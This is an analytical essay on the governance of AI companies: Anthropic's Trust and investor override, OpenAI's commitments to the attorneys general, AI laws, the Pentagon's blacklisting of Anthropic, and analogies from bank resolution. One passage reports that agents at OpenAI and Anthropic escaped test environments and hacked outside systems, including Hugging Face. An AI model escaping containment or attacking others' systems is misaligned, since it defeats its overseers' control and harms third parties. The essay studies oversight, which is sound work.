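Shortly before Anthropic published its prospectus, a Wall Street Journal report, which appeared in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), described the Trust as able to block important company decisions. It can do so mainly indirectly, by electing directors who vote against them. According to loops, the charter before the flotation also required Anthropic to notify the Trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of its shares. An earlier version of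 the charter gave the Trust five days to respond to a transfer of half the voting power, which is very little time to replace a director.

The Trust does have one direct veto. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, requires the company to assess the dangers in a Risk Report. Normally the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment and the resulting plans are good enough. But if Anthropic wants to go ahead largely because other developers' systems already create much the same danger, Sharma explains, both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report.

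A company in a race is likely to make that argument, so the veto could matter. But managers can avoid the veto by arguing that their own safeguards are adequate, which does not require the Trust's approval. The veto also comes from a company policy, which is usually easier to change than a charter.

### Who can override the Trust

Anthropic built in a way for investors to override the Trust. Fried and Reiter call it a "kill switch", but "investor override" is a clearer name because it disables the Trust and leaves the company running. The three accounts of it in circulation largely describe different documents.

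In the oldest account, from 2023, Morley and colleagues wrote that a supermajority of stockholders could amend the Trust and its powers. They called this a "failsafe" against the trustees. Anthropic confirmed that the trustees would not need to consent, but it did not publish the size of the supermajority. In May 2026, Fried and Reiter found that the full details were still not public.

The 85% figure comes from an old version of Anthropic's charter. Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran a website tracking AI companies' safety practices, quoted it in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024). The clause required either 85% of the general vote or large majorities of particular classes of preferred stock. It appears to cover converting the Trust's special stock into ordinary stock, which also required the Trust's consent. If so, stockholders could never have used it against the trustees' wishes.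 In the charter that applied just before the flotation, loops found a similar clause and nothing that let stockholders override the Trust, and inferred that any override must be in the separate trust agreement.

Anthropic filed that agreement with its prospectus in October. Mowshowitz read the prospectus closely and concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The new share classes are consistent with this conclusion. Anthropic is issuing Class E stock to employees other than the co-founders, which has no financial value and carries votes only on limited matters. Popular AI describes those matters as specified protections. Overriding the Trust is probably one of them, which would give the employees a say in whether the co-founders can override it.

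The third account is the best guide to Anthropic as a listed company. How many employees would have to agree is less clear. The threshold matters because a bare majority would be easy to assemble in a crisis, while a nine-in-ten requirement would let a small group of worried researchers protect the Trust by refusing.

Public investors share 49.9% of the general vote, so they could not outvote the co-founders even if all of them agreed. They would also struggle to defend the Trust in court. According to Sharma, outside stockholders can sue to enforce the trust agreement only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year, and they must keep that stake until the case ends. At the flotation's valuation of $1.5 trillion, such a stake would probably be worth tens of billions of dollars. The voting trustees, the company and the co-founders' entity can enforce the agreement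 without meeting these conditions.

### Why investors might need an override

Fried and Reiter warn that overseers may do too much as well as too little. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A goal such as benefiting humanity is so open-ended that a company can't design pay or other incentives that reward overseers for achieving it.
2. The overseers choose their own successors, and investors can't replace them, so they answer to nobody.
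3. Without incentives or accountability, they may harm investors and set back their own mission at the same time.
4. This happened at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, the only two companies where such overseers faced no investor override.
5. An override limits the damage, so investors take a serious risk if they buy shares in a company without one.

The first two premises describe OpenAI and Anthropic well, but the third doesn't follow from them alone. Central bankers also work without performance pay, and many governments make them hard to dismiss so that they can make unpopular decisions, yet most don't act recklessly. Fried and Reiter could reply that the public can tell when a central banker is failing because inflation is easy to measure, while nobody can measure how much safer the world is because a board stopped a model.

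The evidence for the fourth premise is thin. Fried and Reiter find only three companies, including Anthropic, where investors and overseers had sharply conflicting aims from the start. They exclude Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia, which are controlled by mission-minded bodies but have no outside investors. They also exclude Hershey and Novo Nordisk, whose controlling bodies want much the same things as investors. These exclusions are reasonable, but two failures among three companies can't give a reliable failure rate, particularly when one of the two arrangements that failed had worked for about twenty years.

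OpenAI is also an awkward example. Fried and Reiter believe that the directors dismissed Altman at least partly because of the safety mission, but the law firm that reviewed the dismissal attributed it to a loss of trust. The investors' expected losses did not occur either, because the planned share sale went ahead at the same price.

The conclusion is about investors' interests, which may differ from the public's. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that an override makes overseers more likely to do too little, and they don't claim to know whether society would be better off if OpenAI had one. Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper discusses.

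### Ben & Jerry's

In Fried and Reiter's main case, Unilever controlled the operations and finances of Ben & Jerry's, while the independent directors protected its social mission and brand. So either side could claim the right to decide where to sell ice cream.

In July 2021 the directors announced that the Israeli partner's licence would end because they considered sales there inconsistent with the social mission. In court papers, Unilever later accused their chair, Anuradha Mittal, of having "recklessly" focused on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Opponents of the decision boycotted both companies, and several American states sold their Unilever securities. An activist investor intervened, and Unilever's chief executive resigned. The independent directors and Unilever went to court against each other three times.

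Fried and Reiter put the market value that Unilever lost during the dispute in the billions of dollars, but the dispute did not cause all of that loss. Unilever's shares also fell sharply in January 2022 after it tried to buy GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business, a bid that investors disliked and that failed. It is clearer that the directors failed. They had wanted to end the Israeli sales, but their announcement led Unilever to make a permanent arrangement with the partner, which made those sales harder to stop.

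In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. That December Magnum introduced new rules for the Ben & Jerry's board, including a nine-year limit on directors' service. As a result, Mittal and two other long-serving directors lost their seats.

The removals complicate the case for an override. Fried and Reiter classify the Ben & Jerry's directors as fully insulated because the owners had no agreed right to remove them. Yet within a year Unilever used its control of operations to bypass the directors, and its successor then changed the rules for who could serve. At OpenAI, staff and investors reversed the board's decision in five days. In both cases the people who controlled the money or the work defeated the overseers without a formal override. An override might have saved them time and legal fees, and might have discouraged the directors from acting.

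### Why an override might leave the Trust powerless

In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), Stein-Perlman raised the opposite worry, that stockholders might be able to overrule the Trust too easily. Anthropic had told the public that stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent, but not how large a majority they needed, so outsiders could not judge this "failsafe". A few investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might own a large part of the company. If investors who cared mainly about profit could easily assemble the votes, they could take away the Trust's power when it did something they disliked.

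Stein-Perlman then examined the charter and found it more protective than he had expected. On his reading, the Trust's special stock would last until the Trust chose to convert it, and Anthropic couldn't take away the Trust's powers while that stock existed. But the charter would not help if stockholders could rewrite the trust agreement to change who controlled the stock.

Amazon and Google look less threatening since the flotation. Together they own about 28% of Anthropic, but their shares carry no general vote unless sold to an unaffiliated buyer. The seven co-founders now hold the votes that count. Lichtenberg puts their holdings at about 240 million ordinary shares each, worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83. Each has pledged to give away 80% of that, so they have less to gain from a high share price than most founders do. They also founded the company with a safety mission.

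Co-founders, though, can cause an overseer more trouble than investors can. Two of the co-founders are the chief executive and the president, whose decisions the Trust is supposed to check. Stein-Perlman feared that shareholders would strip the Trust of its power in order to protect their profits. The current arrangement may let managers do this to protect their own plans, if employees support them.

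It also gives Fried and Reiter's investors much less protection than they might expect. If the Trust's directors did something ruinous, public shareholders would have to rely on the co-founders to reverse it. Public shareholders would gain influence if the co-founders fell out, because the co-founders' special share follows the split in the public's votes when a majority of co-founders can't agree. The special share disappears if the number of co-founders in the entity that owns it stays below three for 90 days. Investors would then have the whole general vote, and Stein-Perlman's original worry could apply again.

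### Stopping a profitable model on uncertain evidence

Suppose Anthropic's most profitable model passes its standard tests, but a few researchers find signs that it sometimes helps users design dangerous pathogens. Other researchers think the test behind this finding is flawed. The four directors chosen by the Trust vote to withdraw the model, and the other three vote against.

Fried and Reiter would worry that the four directors have little to lose by being wrong. Customers might move to a less careful rival, in which case the directors would have hurt investors and made the world more dangerous. Stein-Perlman would worry that even if the directors are right, the co-founders and employees could overrule the Trust and put the model back on sale.

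A hypothetical calculation shows when each worry is more serious. Suppose a justified withdrawal gives the public a net benefit of 100, a mistaken one harms the public by 20, and the directors are right one time in four.

| What happens to withdrawals | Average benefit to the public |
|---|---|
| No override exists, so all of them stand | 10 |
| Voters reverse all of them | 0 |
| Voters reverse 80%, whether justified or not | 2 |
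| Voters reverse 80% of the mistaken ones and 20% of the justified ones | 17 |

The override is better than no override only in the last row, where voters can usually tell a false alarm from a real one. If they can't, it mostly removes a useful safeguard. But if the directors are so easily alarmed that they are right less than one time in six, their withdrawals do more harm than good on average, and the public would be better off if voters reversed every one.

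Anthropic's employees might be good judges of the evidence, since some of them would have run the tests. But many own shares and might resent directors who had just cut the company's revenue. At OpenAI, more than 90% of the staff signed a letter against their board within days, including people who had doubts about Altman. A similar vote at Anthropic would meet almost any threshold, but it would reflect employees' feelings about their jobs and wealth as much as their views of the test.

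The co-founders might still hesitate, because they would have to override a safety body in public just after it had warned about pathogens. Customers, regulators and some of their own researchers would want an explanation. If the evidence was weak, they could publish it to defend their decision, but overriding the Trust despite strong evidence would be much more embarrassing. Their threat to override the Trust, like the Trust's threat to stop the company, therefore works only if the other side believes it, and trustees who doubted it could refuse to back down. The model would also stay off the market until the vote, which might give researchers time to repeat the disputed test.

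At OpenAI, the people judging the same evidence would have more legal security and much more money at stake. Investors have no formal way to remove the foundation's directors, but a vote to withdraw the model would reduce the value of a holding that may be worth $325 billion. Most of those directors would also have approved the model's release as directors of the business. Anthropic describes its trustees as financially disinterested, and the Trust's one share is worth nothing. If the evidence is uncertain, OpenAI's overseers seem more likely to leave the model on sale, while Anthropic's seem more likely to withdraw it and then face an attempt to overrule them.

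## What governments can do to an AI company

The overseers inside OpenAI and Anthropic have to work with investors, founders and staff who would lose from a shutdown. The legal scholar Roberto Tallarita, whom Fried and Reiter cite, doubted in 2023 that even creative governance structures could restrain the profit motive at a company that needs so much cash. Public officials don't depend on the success of the company's next share sale, but few have the power to stop a whole AI company, and most of the new AI laws provide for much milder measures.

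| Public body | Strongest step it could take | Could this stop the whole company? |
|---|---|---|
| US Congress | Ban a kind of AI development | Yes, but it has passed no such law |
| Delaware attorney general | Ask a court to revoke the charter | Yes, if the court agrees |
| California attorney general | Sue OpenAI over its charitable duties and its 2025 promises | Only indirectly, through a court order |
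| European Commission | Restrict a model in the EU, or fine its developer | No, unless the company depends on EU sales |
| States enforcing their AI safety laws | Fine a developer | No |
| US Department of Defense | Exclude a supplier from its own systems | No, unless the company depends on military sales |

Congress could close a line of business by statute, as it tried to do with TikTok. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. A ban covering every American developer would stop researchers from taking the work to a domestic rival. But it would impose losses on the whole industry at once, which makes it harder to pass and enforce.

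### What happens if OpenAI breaks its promises

The attorneys general of Delaware and California let OpenAI restructure in October 2025 in return for commitments about safety and control. Under California's memorandum with OpenAI, the Superior Court in San Francisco would settle any dispute over the terms. The memorandum sets no fine for a breach and does not let the attorney general halt a model or close the business. He would have to ask a judge to enforce the terms, for example by ordering OpenAI to restore a power it had taken from the safety committee. Neither side can end the memorandum alone, and the attorney general kept all his other legal rights, including those under charity law.

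His agreement not to object also depended on OpenAI having given him accurate and complete information. If it had misled him, he could argue that the agreement was no longer valid. Reversing the restructuring would be painful, though, because investors have since put tens of billions of dollars into ordinary shares.

The Delaware Department of Justice announced similar commitments without specifying a penalty. One was that at least two of the foundation's directors would not sit on the business's board within a year. Stokel-Walker reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the business board's meetings without a vote. Zico Kolter is the other director who serves only on the foundation's board.

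The California terms do more to keep the attorney general informed than to stop OpenAI from acting. OpenAI's senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the foundation's mission committee twice a year. OpenAI must also give the attorney general 21 days' notice of a change of control or a move of either headquarters out of California. A notice that leaves out material facts doesn't count as filed, so the 21 days don't begin.

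Closing OpenAI would hurt California's economy. According to the memorandum, the company provides the state with thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in economic benefits. An attorney general has no shares to protect, but voters who lost their jobs might blame him.

### Whether attorneys general could judge the danger

Delaware's review of the restructuring took more than a year. The attorney general hired outside lawyers and Moelis, an investment bank, to analyse the deal. Those advisers could judge whether the nonprofit was getting a fair price, but a decision to shut down a company might depend on whether its model could help someone make a pathogen, which other experts would have to judge.

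California's attorney general can hire experts at the foundation's expense, but only to review transactions that require the 21-day notice. If a dangerous model appeared without such a transaction, the office would have to pay for its own experts or rely on OpenAI's. It might not hear of the problem at all. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that companies have to publish so little that it is hard to know how well they are governed.

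An attorney general would have a stronger case if the safety committee had ordered OpenAI to hold back a model and the company had released it anyway. The court would decide whether OpenAI had broken its promise to respect the committee's authority, which lawyers can argue without settling how dangerous the model is. The attorney general is therefore a useful backup for Kolter's committee, but would need much stronger evidence of his own if the committee saw no danger.

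### Fines and the European market

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and requires annual independent audits from 2028. These laws mainly force companies to disclose what they are doing.

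The maximum fine is $1 million per violation in California and $1 million for a first violation in New York. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $7.6 million an hour, so the company would take in enough to cover such a fine in about eight minutes. If a company gains more than $1 million by breaking a rule and keeps the gain, the fine won't deter it even if it is certain to be caught. The laws may still help, because an incident report could give an attorney general or a worried director evidence for stronger action.

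The European Commission can do more. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, and Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets it require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, 3% would be about $2 billion, or eleven days' worth.

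A developer that ignored an order to withdraw its model would risk a fine of that size. If more than 3% of its revenue came from EU customers, paying one fine could cost less than leaving the market. But the Commission could open another case, and European customers might not want to depend on an illegal product. Withdrawing from Europe would hurt most developers but would not put them out of business.

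Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's exemption for research covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission can order a finished product off the market but has no authority over the kind of internal testing that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

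### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

The clearest case of a government threatening a leading AI company's business did not involve a dangerous model. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In July 2025, the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms had always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. But the company had no technical way to enforce these limits, because it could not see how the military used Claude or switch off a model once it was running on military systems.

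That autumn the department told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law did not address. He offered to help the department move to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that using the Act would treat the company as essential to national security, while the designation would treat it as a threat.

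Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with the company.

The threat was credible, because Hegseth carried it out as soon as the deadline passed. He had told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers, so he apparently expected to lose little. Anthropic still defied him, saying that removing the limits would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had started the company. In the shutdown game, too, a company may disobey even when punishment is likely, if obeying would harm it nearly as much as the punishment would.

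Like the chain store, the department had a reputation to protect, because it deals with many contractors and all of them were watching. Lin found that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. Trade associations told the court that their members feared the same treatment.

### What the designation would have cut off

Taken literally, Hegseth's announcement came close to a company kill switch. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply the computers Anthropic needs to run Claude, and they also sell services to the US military. They would have had to give up one customer or the other. If they had chosen the military, Anthropic could have lost most of its computing power while keeping its charter, board and offices.

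The formal letters that followed in March were much narrower. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation* explains that the department sent two letters citing different statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts.

| Measure | What it would cut off | Ruling so far |
|---|---|---|
| The president's directive | Sales to all federal agencies | Lin barred agencies from carrying it out |
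| Hegseth's announcement | All business with military contractors | Lin found it unlawful |
| Designation under section 3252 | Sales for national security systems | Lin found it unlawful |
| Designation under section 4713 | Sales for the department's information systems, including through contractors | The appeals court in Washington upheld it |

Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. One partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the US Food and Drug Administration. Given its revenue later that year, Anthropic could probably have survived losing those sales, but it could hardly have survived losing its cloud suppliers.

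### What the courts decided

On 26 March, 27 days after the two announcements, Lin blocked all the measures before her. On 27 August she ruled that they were unlawful. She found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for public criticism of the government, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, and that the company did not meet the legal definition of a supply-chain risk, which refers to sabotage or subversion by an adversary.

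The government's written case rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, a senior defence official, who warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it could not do this, so the government argued instead that it could not trust the company to supply sound models. But the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin took this as a sign that the security concern was a pretext.

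The judge's ruling left the Pentagon free to buy from someone else. She also rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and some of its claims against individual agencies. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, makes a reasonable argument for the department's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). It contends that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. That is a good reason to choose a different supplier, but a much weaker reason to stop an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude in its accounts department.

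The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, was more willing to defer to the department. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that in April the court refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case, although it thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm". The judges considered the financial risk to one company "relatively contained". They did not want to manage how the military obtained AI during an active conflict, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

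On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

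The case was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because that court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business.

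Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic during the dispute. In April, White House officials and Amodei discussed collaborating on Anthropic's Mythos model, and according to news reports, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use it. If agencies come to rely on a company's best model, carrying out a threat against the company will harm the government more.

### Why a usable switch is dangerous

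An official who can credibly threaten to close an AI company can use the threat to demand anything. Hegseth demanded that Anthropic remove two limits it considered necessary for safety. A stronger power to shut the company down would have made that demand harder to refuse. So even if Congress created such a power to prevent an AI disaster, an official could make one more likely by using it to override a company's precautions.

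The holder could also make an honest mistake and close a safe company on bad evidence. Rivals might also persuade the holder to act, since they would gain the closed company's customers. There is no sign that rivals did this to Anthropic, and employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting the company.

The usual ways to prevent abuse of a shutdown power are to limit the grounds for a shutdown, let a court review it, or require several bodies to agree. Each makes abuse harder but also slows down a justified shutdown.

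Section 3252's narrow grounds did not stop Hegseth from applying it to an American company over a contract dispute. Congress had written the section with sabotage by adversaries in mind, and the department's own instructions described foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". The wording helped Anthropic only because a judge enforced it. CCIA, a technology trade association, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals court has widened what counts as a risk under the related statute. Narrow grounds can also exclude a real emergency. If a law allowed closure only after a model had caused deaths, officials could not use it to prevent those deaths. A law that listed specific dangers might not cover a new one.

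Requiring several bodies to agree works better if they judge the evidence separately. In a hypothetical example, carrying out every justified closure would bring the public an expected benefit of 30, and carrying out every mistaken or abusive one would cause the public an expected harm of 60. Each body approves 80% of the justified closures and 30% of the others.

| Bodies that must agree | Justified closures approved | Unjustified closures approved | Net benefit to the public |
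|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 30% | 6 |
| 2 | 64% | 9% | 13.8 |
| 3 | 51% | 3% | 13.7 |

A second approval more than doubles the benefit, but a third adds nothing because it blocks too many justified closures. If half the benefit of a justified closure disappears while the second body deliberates, however, two approvals are worth only 4.2, less than one quick decision. The attack on Hugging Face lasted a weekend, so a second approval that took a week would have come too late.

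The table also depends on the bodies being independent, which several signatures on one document don't guarantee. Before using section 3252, Hegseth had to consult other officials, find in writing that milder measures were not reasonably available, and notify Congress. But he announced the result before this process began. Two officials then recommended the designation based on Michael's memo, and the government's record doesn't describe which milder measures anyone considered.

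Court review protected Anthropic better than these internal checks, but it was slow. Lin issued the temporary order 17 days after the lawsuit was filed, and the D.C. Circuit took 200 days to decide. If the cloud companies had cut Anthropic off on the day of Hegseth's announcement, many customers might have left before Lin could act. A judge who reviewed every shutdown in advance would prevent that, but a dangerous model could keep running during the hearing.

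Lin held that the government had shown no urgency and so should have heard Anthropic first. The law therefore probably already lets officials act before a hearing if they have evidence of an immediate danger. But an official who wants to punish a company can also claim that the matter is urgent. The D.C. Circuit's judges were reluctant to second-guess such a claim in wartime, and they might be just as reluctant if an official said that an AI system was about to escape.

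## Ways to make the power usable in advance

Hegseth apparently expected to lose little by carrying out his threat against Anthropic. Most overseers of an AI company would lose far more by closing it, and the fourth premise of the argument against shutdown threats is that they can't commit in advance to closing it despite that loss. Governments have tried several kinds of precommitment, mostly with banks. Some reduce K, the overseer's loss from a shutdown. Others raise the loss from relenting or give the decision to someone with different preferences.

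### Closing banks by rule

US bank regulators in the 1980s often saw trouble early but responded mildly. *Bank Supervision*, a 1991 report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, found that regulators could and should have taken stronger action in 37 of 72 cases. It recommended a "tripwire system" that would require them to act promptly and forcefully. Later that year Congress passed a law along these lines, called prompt corrective action. It sorts banks by capital, the cushion of shareholders' money that absorbs losses. The table gives two of the measures regulators used in 2011.

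| Category | Capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | Core capital as a share of all assets | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | Limits on some kinds of deposit |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | The bank must produce a plan to restore its capital |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Stricter measures, which can include dismissing managers |
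| Critically undercapitalised | Any | Tangible equity of 2% or less | Regulators must generally close the bank within 90 days |

The deadline works mainly by raising the regulator's loss from relenting. If the regulator would lose 60 by closing the bank (K) and 30 by relenting without a deadline, it will close the bank only if missing the deadline adds more than 30 to the loss from relenting, through lawsuits, hostile hearings and damage to officials' careers.

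GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) gives some evidence that this helped. Federal regulators told GAO that the law let state officials close banks despite heavy pressure to spare them. It also gave those officials a procedure to follow, which mattered because few had closed a bank recently. The 90 days' warning gave buyers time to study a failing bank, which raised their bids and so reduced K.

The law did much less to limit the damage. Between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into one of the three lowest categories, and 270 of them failed, each causing a loss to the deposit insurance fund. The median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets, only slightly below the 29.1% at the 25 banks that failed without crossing a threshold. After GAO allowed for the banks' earlier condition, the law seemed to reduce losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

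The main weakness was that the trigger was a bank's capital. Loans usually go bad before capital falls, so many banks were past saving by the time the rule applied. Regulators had put most of the failed banks on a watch list, typically 631 days before the failure, but this didn't oblige anyone to act. The Federal Reserve OIG (2011), the central bank's inspector general, found that regulators had applied the law appropriately but that its reliance on capital limited what it could do.

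GAO recommended that regulators consider earlier triggers, such as the quality of a bank's loans. It also warned that earlier triggers catch more failing banks but stop more healthy ones. An AI company's overseer would face the same tradeoff with less information. If a test catches only models that can already help someone make a pathogen, the overseer acts late, but a test that models fail sooner will also stop harmless ones.

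### Appointing someone who minds the danger more

In 1985, the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed a different answer to time inconsistency. A government that can't credibly promise low inflation can appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. People then expect low inflation because they know the central banker prefers it, and no rule has to force the decision.

Suppose the public would lose 40 units if an overseer closed an AI company and 30 if the overseer relented. An overseer who shared the public's preferences would relent. A trustee who gave the danger of relenting one and a half times as much weight would count that loss as 45, and so would close the company. If the managers knew this, they would comply, and the public would avoid the loss from a closure.

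Anthropic's trustees own no shares in the company, which lowers their personal K and removes one reason to relent. But it doesn't make them care more about the danger than other people do. Rogoff's proposal would require choosing trustees for their views on AI risk as well as their financial independence.

Research on central banks offers some support for making trustees independent. In 1993 Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower average inflation without slower growth. But the economist Adam Posen argued that those countries also had powerful financial industries that opposed inflation and defended the central bank from politicians. If Posen is right, independent trustees also need allies who would object to their removal. OpenAI's nonprofit had such allies in the attorneys general of California and Delaware, but Anthropic's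 Trust has no obvious equivalent.

Rogoff also found that a central banker who cared only about inflation would respond badly to a shock such as a sudden rise in oil prices, so the best choice is someone who dislikes inflation somewhat more than the public does. In 1992 Susanne Lohmann showed that a government could do better by keeping the right to overrule the central banker but facing a penalty for using it. The penalty has to be large enough to protect ordinary decisions and small enough for the government to accept in an emergency. Anthropic's investor override might work this way if using it embarrassed the co-founders enough, but the embarrassment could also fail to deter them when deterrence mattered most.

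Delegation fails if the people who appoint the overseer can replace it once they dislike its decisions. Companies may also refuse to appoint an overseer they can't remove. Fried and Reiter predict that few firms will choose such an arrangement after the troubles at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, and advise regulators not to count on it.

### Writing the plan for a closure beforehand

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required the largest banks to write plans for their own bankruptcy, soon known as living wills. A good plan reduces K because the authorities can look up which parts of the bank have to keep running, where its cash is and which contracts would end.

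In April 2016 the Federal Reserve and the FDIC jointly rejected the resolution plans of five banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America, as not credible, and gave the banks until October to fix them. Four did, but Wells Fargo did not. In December the regulators barred it from setting up new international banking units or acquiring non-bank subsidiaries, and it produced an acceptable plan the following spring.

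These rejections show that regulators can make banks prepare. The regulators used a modest penalty that they could easily impose, and the banks spent money and simplified their structures to avoid it. Regulators may not use the finished plans, however. The Swiss authorities had a plan ready for Credit Suisse and chose a takeover instead.

A living will for an AI company could list which hospitals and government departments would need a replacement service and who would provide it, but it would date quickly. Anthropic's fixed purchase commitments rose almost fivefold in the first half of 2026, so a plan written that January would have been badly out of date by July. The company would also write the plan itself, and it might prefer to make its closure look difficult.

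### Removing the owners and keeping the service

Nobody can close a water company, because its customers have no other supply. The law in England and Wales instead lets the High Court put a failing one into special administration, in which an administrator runs the company until it has been restructured and has new owners. The water keeps flowing while shareholders and lenders take losses, so the procedure reduces customers' share of K without protecting investors.

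Britain used a similar procedure in November 2021 for Bulb, an energy supplier with about 1.5 million customers. The customers kept their gas and electricity, and another supplier took over the business a year later. But Bulb had run out of money, so its case is weak evidence of whether ministers would remove the owners of a company that could still pay its bills.

Thames Water, which serves 16 million people, has been a longer test. The EFRA Committee's *Reject Thames Water investors* (2026), a report by members of Parliament, argues that special administration, in which a court puts an administrator in charge of the company, should be a credible threat that encourages good management. The law allows it for serious performance failures as well as for insolvency. But the rules on performance are so vague that an application could lead to a legal battle, and the committee concluded that insolvency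 was the only credible trigger. Thames Water could therefore go on polluting rivers and leaking water without much fear of being put into administration.

Ministers' statements fit this conclusion. In Parallel Parliament's *Thames Water* (2025), a minister calls special administration the "ultimate enforcement tool" and says the bar for using it is high. Parallel Parliament (2026) reports that in January 2026 the government told MPs it "would not hesitate" to apply for special administration if Thames Water became insolvent, but wanted a market-led solution. Even insolvency wouldn't make special administration automatic, because ministers and Ofwat, the water regulator, can choose whether to apply, as an MP points out in Westminster Brief's *Future of Thames Water*.

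Thames Water's shareholders abandoned the company in 2024, and its senior lenders have since tried to take it over. In March 2026 the lenders offered £3.35 billion of new equity. In July they said that a "golden share", which would let the government enforce their promises, might help keep the company out of public ownership. By December they were offering such a share and £3.5 billion of equity, according to Reuters' *Thames Water’s creditors offer $4.58 billion in equity in rescue bid* (2026).

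They would also write off £6.4 billion of the main class of debt, about 40% of it (Wraight, 2026, *Thames Water board recommends L&VW recapitalisation to Ofwat*). The company would pay all its outstanding fines without charging customers. But the plan depends on changes to Ofwat's spending settlement. The board recommended the plan on 1 December, and Ofwat had not decided by 2 December. Meanwhile, the lenders have agreed to postpone debts due in 2027 until March 2028, subject to a court hearing in January (Wraight, 2026, *Thames Water signs support deal with creditors holding over £12bn*).

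The threat probably helped improve the lenders' offer, although they would have lost money on an insolvent company anyway. It did little to prevent the preceding years of poor service. A similar regime for AI companies would have the same gap unless its law clearly defined dangerous conduct, because a profitable company like Anthropic may be solvent when its models cause alarm.

### A penalty that was easy to keep

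In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets. Employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, and the cap was to stay until the bank improved its governance and controls. The Fed lifted the cap in June 2025.

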